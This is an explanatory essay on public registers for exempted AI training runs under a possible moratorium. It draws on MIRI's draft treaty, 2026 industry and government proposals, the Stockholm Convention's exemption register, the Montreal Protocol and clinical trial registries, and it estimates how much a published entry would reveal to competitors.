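# Public registers of exempted AI training runs and the limits of transparency

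## What a register of exempted training runs would record, and for whom

Proposals to halt or cap the training of the most powerful AI models usually allow exceptions, such as a medical model or a safety test. A public register of exempted training runs would list those exceptions. Nobody keeps such a list, since no moratorium on AI training appears to be in force as of December 2026. Other fields do publish their exceptions; the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals, has a public register of them. For AI there are draft treaties, a few laws and a political debate that has moved quickly since the summer.

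### Training runs and how to measure them

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets the parameters. The computer makes a prediction from a batch of data, measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this many times.

A treaty needs a wider definition, or developers would rename what they do to avoid the rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes pre-training, the long first run on very large datasets, and post-training, the later runs that adapt the model. The paper contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute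 (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This equals the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that capacity in use, and the length of the run in seconds. The draft uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its reference, which does 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. An 8-bit format doubles that rate, and a realistic utilisation of 50 percent brings it back to 990 trillion. Sixteen such chips therefore need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

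Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. Compute serves as a proxy. Developers can estimate it in advance, and inspectors can check it because large runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

However, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. After three years at that pace, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that had once taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, accepts that for this reason a compute cap alone will not pause AI development, and the MIRI draft also restricts research into better training methods. A FLOP figure in a register would therefore reveal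 little about a model's ability without the date of the run.

### A moratorium with exemptions

A moratorium here means an agreed halt on training runs above a set size, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions are met. An exemption permits a run, or a class of runs, that the moratorium would otherwise forbid.

Under the MIRI draft, a developer may carry out a new training run below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and larger runs are banned. For post-training, including any further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban starts at 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

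Two bodies would run the system. The Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general whom the Council appoints, and any Council member could veto the Technical Body's decisions.

Article IV(4) of the draft lets the technical body grant exemptions, called "carveouts", for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the director-general deems safe. A carveout can permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight, or it can create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored band. The article includes no application procedure, no test for "safe", no time limit and no duty to give reasons.

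It also leaves two gaps that a register would have to deal with. First, carveouts attach to activities, so one decision about self-driving cars might cover dozens of runs by several companies, and a list of decisions would not show each run. Second, it is unclear whether a carveout can lift the lower limit that applies to post-training. A hospital group adapting an existing large model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP would exceed the post-training limit but fall within the range where carveouts give a presumption of approval. Such requests may well be common, since adapting a model costs far less than building one.

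### What the developer reports, and who sees it

Under Article IV(2), a member state must report every run above 10²² FLOP to the technical body before it starts. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The body's staff may read the code and data at the facility under supervision, with logs of who looked at what, and may ask for further documents. American and Chinese inspectors must each be physically present and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods from an approved list, and they may not take away storage devices or data. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour.

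Most of the mandatory contents are far too bulky and sensitive to publish. They also omit information that a reader of a register would want, such as the purpose of the run, which is the whole basis of an exemption. A usable entry would need at least the developer, purpose, ground for the exemption, permitted FLOP, dates and any conditions. It should also state the threshold in force at the time, because the director-general can change thresholds for thirty days without the Council's approval where delay would be a security risk.

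Article X(4) of the draft obliges the technical body to pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China, while other members get much less information.

| Information | Technical body | United States and China | Other member states | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports before a run | Yes | Yes | No right to see them | No |
| Exemptions granted | Grants them | Yes, with a veto | No right to see them | No |
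| Inventory of large chip clusters | Yes | Yes | No right to see it | No |
| Tests of finished models | Yes | Yes | Summary, if the body chooses | Only in exceptional cases |
| Reasons for action against a violator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chip inventory is the only part of the treaty text that works like a standing register. Each state files the location, type and quantity of its AI chips within 120 days of the agreement's start and updates the filing at least every 90 days. The filing is confidential and does not record who has permission to train what.

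Only two provisions deal with informing the public, and neither covers exemptions. Under Article XII(6), a state that takes action against a suspected violator, up to sabotage or an airstrike, must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. Under Article XIII(3), the director-general may release detailed information about the body's reviews of models if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, describes test details as secret by default. An appendix on how states might work up to the treaty mentions "limited public disclosures" about emerging risks at an early stage, but not about exemptions.

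The MIRI draft would permit a secret exemption for a run of any size, as long as neither the United States nor China objected. Scher and colleagues worry mainly that the two countries will not trust each other, and giving both full access addresses that worry directly. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes regular, detailed reports despite its confidentiality rule, which suggests that they see room for more openness than their text requires.

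### Where the politics stands

No government has taken up the MIRI draft, and most of the influential voices in 2026 have asked for something milder. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

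Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also signed, and went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. Gibson reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) that leaders of other large AI companies backed the call for a slowdown within days.

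The White House answered with a voluntary accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed it on 29 September, and that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu summarised one of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

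In November, Amodei (2026) outlined principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states may exceed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that federal law should be a minimum standard but regards Anthropic's safety standards as woefully inadequate.

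OpenAI's proposals come closest to a system of permissions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested industry-wide limits, with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as the shared measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

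The bill closest to a moratorium is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and certain precursors and pause advanced development, according to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...", published in the magazine Reason in November. The bill has not become law.

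A formal moratorium with exemptions is therefore some way off, but the question of publication arises even without one. If companies must show adequate safeguards before each step up, somebody has to judge whether they have done so, and that judgement can be published or kept secret, just as an exemption can. The choice of measure also matters. A developer can estimate FLOP before a run, but perplexity can be measured only once a model has been trained, so prior permission based on perplexity would have to rely on a forecast.

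### Three audiences

The body that grants exemptions needs to see nearly everything to judge a request. It does not need a public register for this, but it has nobody to check its decisions.

Other states want assurance that their rivals are not using exemptions to get ahead. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China see every report and have inspectors on site, so a Chinese official would read an American company's training code before approving its run. A short public entry could reveal very little to either government. But a member such as India or France would be bound by the same limits and have no right to learn who is exempt. That seems a weak basis for an agreement that aims at global membership.

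The public includes researchers, journalists, campaigners and company employees. An engineer who knows of a large run can check whether it is on the list only if they can read the list. But rival developers and states outside the agreement can also read anything that is published, so a public entry must contain only information that is safe for the least friendly reader to have. Most designs worth considering therefore use confidentiality tiers, which are classes of information that each have their own permitted readers.

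Publicity may also help enforce the agreement, because a violation harms a state's reputation only if others find out about it. Finke assumes, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, and concludes that the main reason to comply would then be to avoid that harm.

### Four abuses

*An undeclared run* is one that needed a report or an exemption and has neither. If the register is complete, a busy data centre or a new model with no matching entry calls for an explanation. Evidence of the run itself has to come from outside the register, such as from satellite images, power use or a whistleblower. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000 H100s, but they are much less sure about sites with 1,000.

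*An oversized run* has an exemption but uses more compute than its terms allow. Outsiders could estimate whether this had happened if the entry included the permitted total, the number of chips and the dates. On the assumptions above, 10,000 H100s would complete a permitted run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in under six days. If the same chips were still working on it after two weeks, they could have done 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would justify an inspection but would not prove a breach, since the chips might have been idle or serving customers for part of the time. Chip counts are among the details that a developer would least like to publish. Audited disclosures of how a company uses its computing power are one possible substitute.

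*A diverted run* stays within its permitted size but serves another purpose. A company might obtain an exemption for a medical model and train a general-purpose one, with medical records as a small part of the data. Inspectors who can read the code and data are far better able to notice this than the public. Outsiders can compare the stated purpose with the eventual product if the register entry is more specific than "medical technology". Diversion can also happen after the exempted run. The draft's general rules let a developer train a model further without reporting it if the additional training is below 10²² FLOP, so a developer could repurpose a genuine medical model without disclosing it, unless the exemption forbade this.

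*Favouritism* differs from the others because the authority is at fault, not the developer. The authority grants exemptions to some applicants and refuses equally good requests from others because of nationality, money or political connections. The draft is rather vulnerable to this. The director-general owes the job to the Executive Council and applies no published test, and the only two governments with a veto are home to most of the leading developers. Each might approve exemptions for the other's national champions in exchange for the same treatment. Giving inspectors more access would not help, since both inspecting governments would be parties to the bargain. Other states and the public could detect favouritism, but only from the pattern across many decisions, so they would need to know which applicants were refused as well as which succeeded.

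## Two working models: chemical exemptions and clinical trials

Governments and medical researchers have kept public registers of this kind for about twenty years. Under the Stockholm Convention, states list the banned chemicals they still intend to use. Organisers of clinical trials describe each study in a public database, ideally before they recruit anyone. The chemical register is the closer match to a moratorium, because it records exceptions to a ban. Trial registries cover lawful research, but outsiders have used them with some success to catch sponsors who hide or alter their studies.

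### How a chemical gets its exemptions

The Stockholm Convention covers toxic chemicals that break down slowly, travel long distances and build up in fatty tissue. Every two years its member states meet as the Conference of the Parties, which can add a chemical to Annex A (for elimination) or Annex B (for restriction). When it adds a chemical, it also decides which uses may continue for a while. The convention's *Specific Exemptions* lists seven categories of permitted use for UV-328, an additive that protects paint and plastic from sunlight. They range from car bumpers to photographic paper.

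A state that wants to rely on one of these categories notifies the convention's secretariat. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Specific Exemptions and Acceptable Purposes*, staff there check that an authorised government body sent the form, that the exemption is still available and that the information is complete and unambiguous. They do not judge whether the country needs the chemical. The secretariat then publishes the entry on the website. The conference makes the substantive decision when it creates the category, and each state claims the exemption afterwards.

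Article 4 of the treaty requires the register to be public, but the only contents it requires are the types of exemption, the parties that hold them and the expiry dates. The full text appears in the Stockholm Convention's *Revised review process for entries in the Register of Specific Exemptions*. In practice the register also has columns for quantity, purpose, reasons and remarks, which states fill in to varying degrees. The register leaves out exemptions that every party may use without registering, such as the one for old equipment containing PCBs, a family of industrial oils.

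### South Africa's entries

South Africa's most recent entries began with a notice in the government gazette on 30 November 2023. In *Specific exemptions available for application for two industrial chemicals* (2023), the Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment gave companies 60 days to apply for exemptions for UV-328 and Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant. It asked what they used the chemicals for, who made them, which countries they came from and which exemptions the companies wanted. The department would then register on the country's behalf. It warned that it might publish the comments, but companies could object to being named.

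The Stockholm Convention's register now has five South African entries for UV-328 and one for Dechlorane Plus. Each carries a remark that it summarises applications from several companies, but none names a company. Some entries give detailed figures. For the film in display screens, South Africa lists 0.013 grams of UV-328 per part and 500 parts a year, or 6.5 grams a year. Another entry covers 35,000 vehicles with less than a gram in each. The entries for photographic paper and replacement parts give no quantity. Officials seem to have copied the reasons for the exemptions from the applications. One reason is that companies could not sell their vehicles in South Africa without an exemption.

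The department started again on 16 February 2026 with *Informing the industry, interested, and affected parties about the specific exemptions available* (2026). This notice covers a new aircraft use of UV-328 and two groups of chemicals that the conference had listed in 2025: medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs), which make plastics flexible, and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, which repel water and grease. Companies had only 30 days this time and had to explain, with evidence, why they were not using safer alternatives.

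That evidence goes to the department in Pretoria. The international register has no column for it, so a foreign reader cannot see how strong the evidence was or whether the department refused any company.

### What the entries contain

The Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions* has a separate list for each chemical. The table shows how many entries are still in force on six of these lists. It uses versions from different dates up to November 2026 and leaves out entries that have since expired.

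| Chemical | Entries | Parties | Entries with a quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dechlorane Plus | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| UV-328 | 21 | 5 | 3 |
| PFOA (coatings, firefighting foam) | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| PFOS (firefighting foam) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hexa- and heptabromodiphenyl ether (flame retardants) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tetra- and pentabromodiphenyl ether (flame retardants) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 71 | 14 | 7 |

A further flame retardant, decaBDE, had 16 entries in April 2024, although some of them had already passed their expiry dates.

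Only 14 parties appear in the table, though the convention had 186 in late 2023. Many of the others presumably do not use these chemicals or have found substitutes, but some are not bound by the bans. Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions* reports that about 20 countries, including India, have declared that a new listing applies to them only once they ratify it. A missing entry can therefore mean that a state does not use the chemical, never accepted the ban, or is breaking the rules, and the register alone does not show which.

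An entry is also poor evidence that anyone is using the chemical. Argentina reported under the Stockholm Convention that it seemed to have no imports or use of firefighting foam containing PFOA, but it registered an exemption in case some old foam remained in a building. It did the same for medical implants because its health ministry did not know whether any contained PFOA. Türkiye registered seven exemptions for UV-328, giving the same reason for each: "Country data not yet established". Registering takes a state almost no effort, so a cautious government will claim any exemption it might conceivably need.

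Some older entries are more informative. When China had an exemption for chlordane, a termite poison, it reported that annual output was about 500 tonnes and that nine companies could make the chemical, of which six were doing so. The Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* still lists those figures, along with the European Union's figure of 13,000 tonnes a year for a flame retardant in building insulation. Governments have sometimes voluntarily published the scale of an exempted industry, and even the number of producers.

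### Expiry, extension and closure

By default, a registration expires five years after the chemical's listing takes effect. For example, South Africa's exemption for UV-328 in new vehicle parts ends on 26 February 2030. The conference sometimes sets longer periods. Replacement parts containing UV-328 may stay in use until the article wears out or 2044, whichever is sooner. The exemption for medical equipment is due for review by 2041 but has no fixed end date.

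A state that wants more time must send the secretariat a report justifying its continued need at least 12 months before the last conference that precedes the expiry date. The secretariat sends the report to all parties and observers at least 11 months before the conference and asks for relevant information, which is due five months later. It then reviews the material, including the availability of alternatives, and circulates its own report at least three months before the conference. The conference can extend an exemption by up to five years. If the conference keeps meeting every two years, South Africa would have to justify its exemption for vehicle parts in 2028 for a decision in 2029.

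States have used this procedure only once, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. South Korea wanted to keep firefighting foams containing PFOA and the related chemical PFOS. It explained that it had already banned the manufacture, import and sale of these foams, but that airports and petrochemical plants might need the remaining stockpiles in a large fire if the alternatives were not effective enough (Council of the European Union, 2025).

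The secretariat circulated the request on 8 May 2024. Guatemala, Nigeria, Myanmar, the European Union and Peru responded between July and October. Korea then revised the request in December, and the 2025 conference granted an extension to 2 June 2030. The Stockholm Convention has published the original request, the revision and the secretariat's review. This is a much better public record than an ordinary entry provides, but the quantity column for Korea's PFOA foam still read "Not provided" in May 2026.

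Korea had eight other PFOA entries due to lapse on 2 June 2026, covering uses such as semiconductor manufacturing and photographic film. The conference extended only the exemption for foam. The best feature of the system is probably that an exemption ends unless a government makes a public case for keeping it.

Article 4 also provides that once no party is registered for a type of exemption, no party can register for it again. Viet Nam once estimated that it used 15,000 tonnes of short-chain chlorinated paraffins a year, and China had exemptions for them in products from conveyor belts to waterproof paint. These registrations expired in December 2023, and the Stockholm Convention has closed the category to all parties. The rule gives a state some reason to keep an exemption it hardly needs, because it could not register again if no other party held one.

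### The dispute over the 2025 exemptions

An expert committee normally studies a chemical before the conference lists it. But Therese Karlsson of IPEN, an international network of groups campaigning against toxic chemicals, told Down To Earth that states had introduced many exemptions at the 2025 conference in Geneva "without having gone through any kind of scientific review". Countries added to an already long list of exemptions for MCCPs, and India and others sought more for chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, citing food security.

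The decision on UV-328 caused particular anger because the conference had already agreed to ban the chemical in 2023. Ethiopia proposed to reopen the listing and add the aircraft exemption. Giulia Carlini of the Center for International Environmental Law, an American nonprofit, called the decision unprecedented and thought it put the treaty's credibility in question. Karlsson feared that countries and companies would stop treating a listing as final.

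In *At UN meeting, governments grant unprecedented continued use of toxic chemicals*, IPEN objected that the conference had approved a long list of exemptions for decaBDE when the experts had recommended only one, for car spare parts. Some of the approved exemptions last until 2036.

Ethiopia replied that certain uses in civilian and military aircraft had no viable alternative, according to the trade site ChemRadar. The European Union would accept an aircraft exemption if it was as short as possible and lasted no more than five years, according to the negotiating position published by EU Monitor. The final exemption, in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), allows use but not production and expires by the end of 2030. These limits are a reasonable response to the fear of an open-ended loophole, but they do not address Karlsson's point about scientific review.

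The register does at least show who claimed the exemption. In March 2026 it listed only Trinidad and Tobago, not Ethiopia or the European Union. It was still early, since the amendment would not take full effect until October, although states could already apply it provisionally. If Trinidad and Tobago is still the only holder in a few years, critics will have a good argument that aviation never needed the exemption.

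### Methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol

Individual requests get much closer scrutiny under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. Developed countries had to give up methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, by 2005 except for critical uses. To get an exemption, a country must show that it has no technically and economically feasible alternative and that going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market.

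An expert committee reviews each request and publishes the amount sought beside the amount it recommends. The parties then agree on tonnages for each country and use. American exemptions fell from about 9,500 tonnes for 2005 to about 235 tonnes for 2016, the last year for which the United States requested any. Because the tables give separate figures for uses such as strawberry fields and cured pork, outsiders could see which industries were giving up the gas.

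However, fumigation of traded goods to stop the spread of pests needs no such request. Countries report the totals but don't have to defend each use before an expert committee. This blanket exemption covers roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide, far more than the remaining critical uses. An AI treaty could easily end up in the same position, with careful public scrutiny of a few named runs and none of a broad class of "safety research".

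### Why trials are registered before the first patient

Clinical trials test treatments on people. The sponsor, often a drug company or a university, can easily mislead by leaving an unfavourable trial unpublished, or by measuring many outcomes and reporting whichever looks best. If researchers test a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

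Registration guards against both practices if it happens before the first patient enrols. The sponsor does not yet know how the trial will turn out, so it cannot register only the successes. It also has to name its primary outcome, the main result by which it will judge the treatment, before it has any data. Registries keep dated versions of each entry, so later changes are visible. Registration after the trial offers much weaker protection, because the sponsor may already have seen the results.

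*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the journal literature with the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, which had received the plans of 74 antidepressant trials in advance. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and researchers published 37 of these. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished and published 11 in a way that made the drug look effective. A doctor reading the journals would have thought nearly every trial had succeeded, when only about half had.

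The World Health Organization's minimum data set for a trial has 24 items. Ten identify the trial and the people behind it: the registry number, any other identifying numbers, registration date, public and scientific titles, funders, main and secondary sponsors, and contacts for public and scientific questions. Seven describe the science: the condition, the treatment, who may take part, the type of study, the target sample size, the primary outcome and the key secondary outcomes. The remaining seven cover ethics review, countries, the date of first enrolment, recruitment status, completion date, summary results and plans for sharing patient data. An entry must identify the drug but need not explain how to manufacture it. US law also allows some details about unapproved medical devices to stay unpublished for a time.

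### How well sponsors comply

Journals did a great deal to make registration normal. In September 2004 a group of leading medical editors announced that they would consider new trials for publication only if the sponsor had registered them before enrolling patients. The rule applied to trials starting from July 2005, and older trials had until September of that year to register. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that entries in the main American registry rose 73 percent in those five months, from 13,153 to 22,714.

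Many trials were still poorly registered. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009) examined 323 published trials in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*. Only 147 had a registration that predated the end of the trial and clearly stated the primary outcome. Of these, 46 had a different primary outcome in the published article. The team could tell what kind of result the change favoured in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant one.

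Late registration has remained common. *Prospective registration and reporting of trial number in randomised clinical trials* (Al-Durra, Nolan and colleagues, 2020) examined 10,500 trial reports from 2018. About 71 percent gave a registration number. Of the roughly 7,200 trials whose registration timing the team could establish, only about 42 percent had registered before enrolment began.

American law also requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on the registry, normally within a year of completing the main data collection. DeVito, Bass and Goldacre (2020) measured compliance with this rule in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, published in the Lancet. They downloaded the whole registry every month from March 2018 to September 2019 and identified 4,209 trials with results due. Sponsors had reported results on time for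 41 percent of these trials, and on time or late for 64 percent. Companies complied considerably more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations that ran many trials complied more often than those that ran few. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not imposed any.

A 2022 audit by the inspector general of the US health department found a similar problem in trials funded by the government's own National Institutes of Health. Of 72 trials with results due in 2019 or 2020, researchers had reported results on time for 35 and late for 12, and had not reported results for the other 25.

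These are poor figures for a legal duty, but DeVito and colleagues could calculate them without inspection powers or leaked documents. Anyone can use the dates in the registry to work out when a report is due, then check whether the results are there. The Stockholm register has nothing comparable. An outsider can see that New Zealand has an exemption for UV-328 in blood collection tubes, but there is no later filing to check how much it used.

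### What carries over to AI

Like the Stockholm Convention, the MIRI draft treaty attaches its carveouts to types of activity. If the public sees only the runs that take place under a carveout, it will miss the most important decision, which is what types of activity to exempt. Publishing proposals for new categories, and the expert advice on them, therefore seems at least as worthwhile as publishing the individual entries. An AI register should also avoid South Africa's practice of merging several companies into one national entry, which would make favouritism and oversized runs very hard to spot.

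Automatic expiry would work well for AI training runs, but five years is far too long. The compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which would compound to a factor of 243 over five years. An exemption for 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model that had once required more than 10²⁶. The Stockholm procedure for extensions would also be too slow, since Korea waited about a year for a decision and many training runs would finish sooner.

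The lack of commercial objections to the chemical register is weak evidence that an AI register would raise none. UV-328 has been in production since the 1970s, and a rival learns almost nothing from reading that a country still uses it in car parts. The existence of a large training run may be a secret, and knowing its size and timing could help a competitor. Drug trials are a somewhat closer comparison, because an entry tells rivals which treatment a company is testing and for what condition. But patents often protect the drug, while a new training method may have no protection except secrecy.

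Trial registries also depend on published articles, which researchers compare with the original entries to catch altered outcomes. Outsiders could make a similar comparison for an AI model only if the company releases it. If the company keeps the model for its own use, there may be nothing public to examine, and inspectors would have to make the comparison instead.

Finally, registering helps a trial sponsor publish in a good journal, but AI companies can sell a model without any journal's approval. The American experience suggests that a legal duty to register is a weak substitute for that incentive when fines are not imposed, so registration would have to give developers something they need. For instance, data-centre operators could refuse to start any run above the threshold without a valid entry number, although this would not help where the developer owns the data centre.

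## What a published entry would tell a competitor

Rivals already assume that every leading AI company is training a large model. They would like to know how large it is, when it will be ready and what makes it good. A register could reveal some of this without containing any technical secrets, because rivals could use simple arithmetic to estimate some of the main quantities in a training run from others.

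### Compute

Suppose an entry permits a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. On H100 chips, at their 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation, the run takes 10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. With 100,000 chips it would last 29 days. Developers probably use 8-bit numbers for most frontier runs, according to the *Methodology* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. That would double the speed and cut the run to about 15 days.

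A rival can also estimate the model's size from its training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains the usual rule of thumb, C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², so 10²⁶ FLOP implies about 0.9 trillion parameters and 18 trillion tokens.

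These rules can be badly wrong for a real model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the true figures for one such model. From its training compute of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a rival would have guessed 160 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 actually has 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The guesses are off by a factor of more than four.

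The main reason is that DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Training compute depends on the parameters used for each token, so a competitor can't work out the total parameter count from a FLOP figure. Developers also often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to serve to customers.

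Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to infer a model's size from its total training compute. In this later stage, the model attempts tasks such as coding problems, and software scores the attempts and adjusts the parameters to favour the successful ones. Generating attempts uses a lot of compute but adds no parameters, and a rival who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it went to this stage. The table applies the two rules to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP under different assumptions.

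| Assumption | Total parameters | Pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All pretraining, 20 tokens per parameter | 0.91 trillion | 18 trillion |
| All pretraining, 200 tokens per parameter | 0.29 trillion | 58 trillion |
| Half the compute on reinforcement learning | 0.65 trillion | 13 trillion |
| Nine tenths on reinforcement learning | 0.29 trillion | 5.8 trillion |
| All pretraining, one parameter in eight active | 7.3 trillion | 18 trillion |

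If the register gave only an order of magnitude, such as 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, the range of possible parameter counts would widen again. Under the simple rule, parameters grow with the square root of compute, so a tenfold band in compute gives only about a threefold band in parameters, from 0.9 to 2.9 trillion. The band would obscure the number of chips more, since that could vary tenfold for a run of known length. It would also make cheating easier, because a developer with permission for 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could use four times as much without leaving its published band.

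Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in 2025, it probably thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, as Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* A competitor that saw GPT-4.5's large FLOP figure in a register would have worried more than it needed to.

### Dates, site and purpose

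A rival could use the dates of a run to guess roughly when to expect a new product, and might bring forward its own launch. The end date is probably more useful than the start date, though a company may wait months to release a finished model. Anthropic has already volunteered similar information. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

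Naming the site of a training run would often reveal more about who uses the data centre than about the data centre itself. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, already puts one Nebraska data centre at 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 megawatts of computing equipment and a cost of $9 billion, and projects growth to 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. But it lists Google DeepMind as only a speculative user. AI companies rent much of their computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and they often keep the arrangement for a particular site secret. A register entry with a developer's name and an address would reveal who uses the site to anyone, including a thief or saboteur.

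A training run's purpose is awkward to publish because it is the detail that both outsiders and rivals need most. Describing it as "medical technology" would not alert rivals, but it would not help outsiders notice that the developer had diverted the run either. "A model that predicts how antibodies bind to viruses" would be a much better standard to hold the developer to, but it would also reveal that the company was entering that business, perhaps a year before it had anything to sell.

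### Architecture, data and expected abilities

The architecture field describes the design of the network. Even one word in it could be valuable to a competitor, because it shows which ideas a well-funded laboratory considers worth a large run. Most companies train language models to predict the next token. If an entry showed that one of them was about to use 10²⁶ FLOP on text diffusion, which instead refines a whole passage in steps, other laboratories would look at the method again. The field would do little to help outsiders detect abuse, so the case for publishing it is weak.

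The amount of training data is sensitive because a rival that also knows the compute can estimate the model's size without guessing the ratio of tokens to parameters. For example, a model trained on 50 trillion tokens with 10²⁶ FLOP would have 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 5 × 10¹³), or about 330 billion, active parameters, provided that pretraining used nearly all the compute. Disclosing the sources of the data could expose licensing deals or a new way of generating synthetic text. It could also help the public notice diversion, since a supposed medical model should not need millions of software repositories. A broad description of the kinds of data might serve that purpose without naming suppliers.

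A forecast of the model's abilities would give competitors the most direct capability roadmap. Developers can make such forecasts to some extent. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that pretraining loss can predict the strength of a model after pretraining (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Inspectors have good reason to want the forecast, but the public would find it hard to check before the run, and it would be out of date soon afterward.

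### Fields in combination

Withholding the FLOP figure would achieve little if the register still gave the site and dates. For example, an entry might list a 30-day run at the Omaha data centre. Each H100-equivalent can perform 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and at 40 percent use the whole site could do about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical range for large runs, and its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. Together these suggest a range of 2 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer may have used only part of the site, so this is closer to a ceiling than an estimate, but it would still be useful to many competitors.

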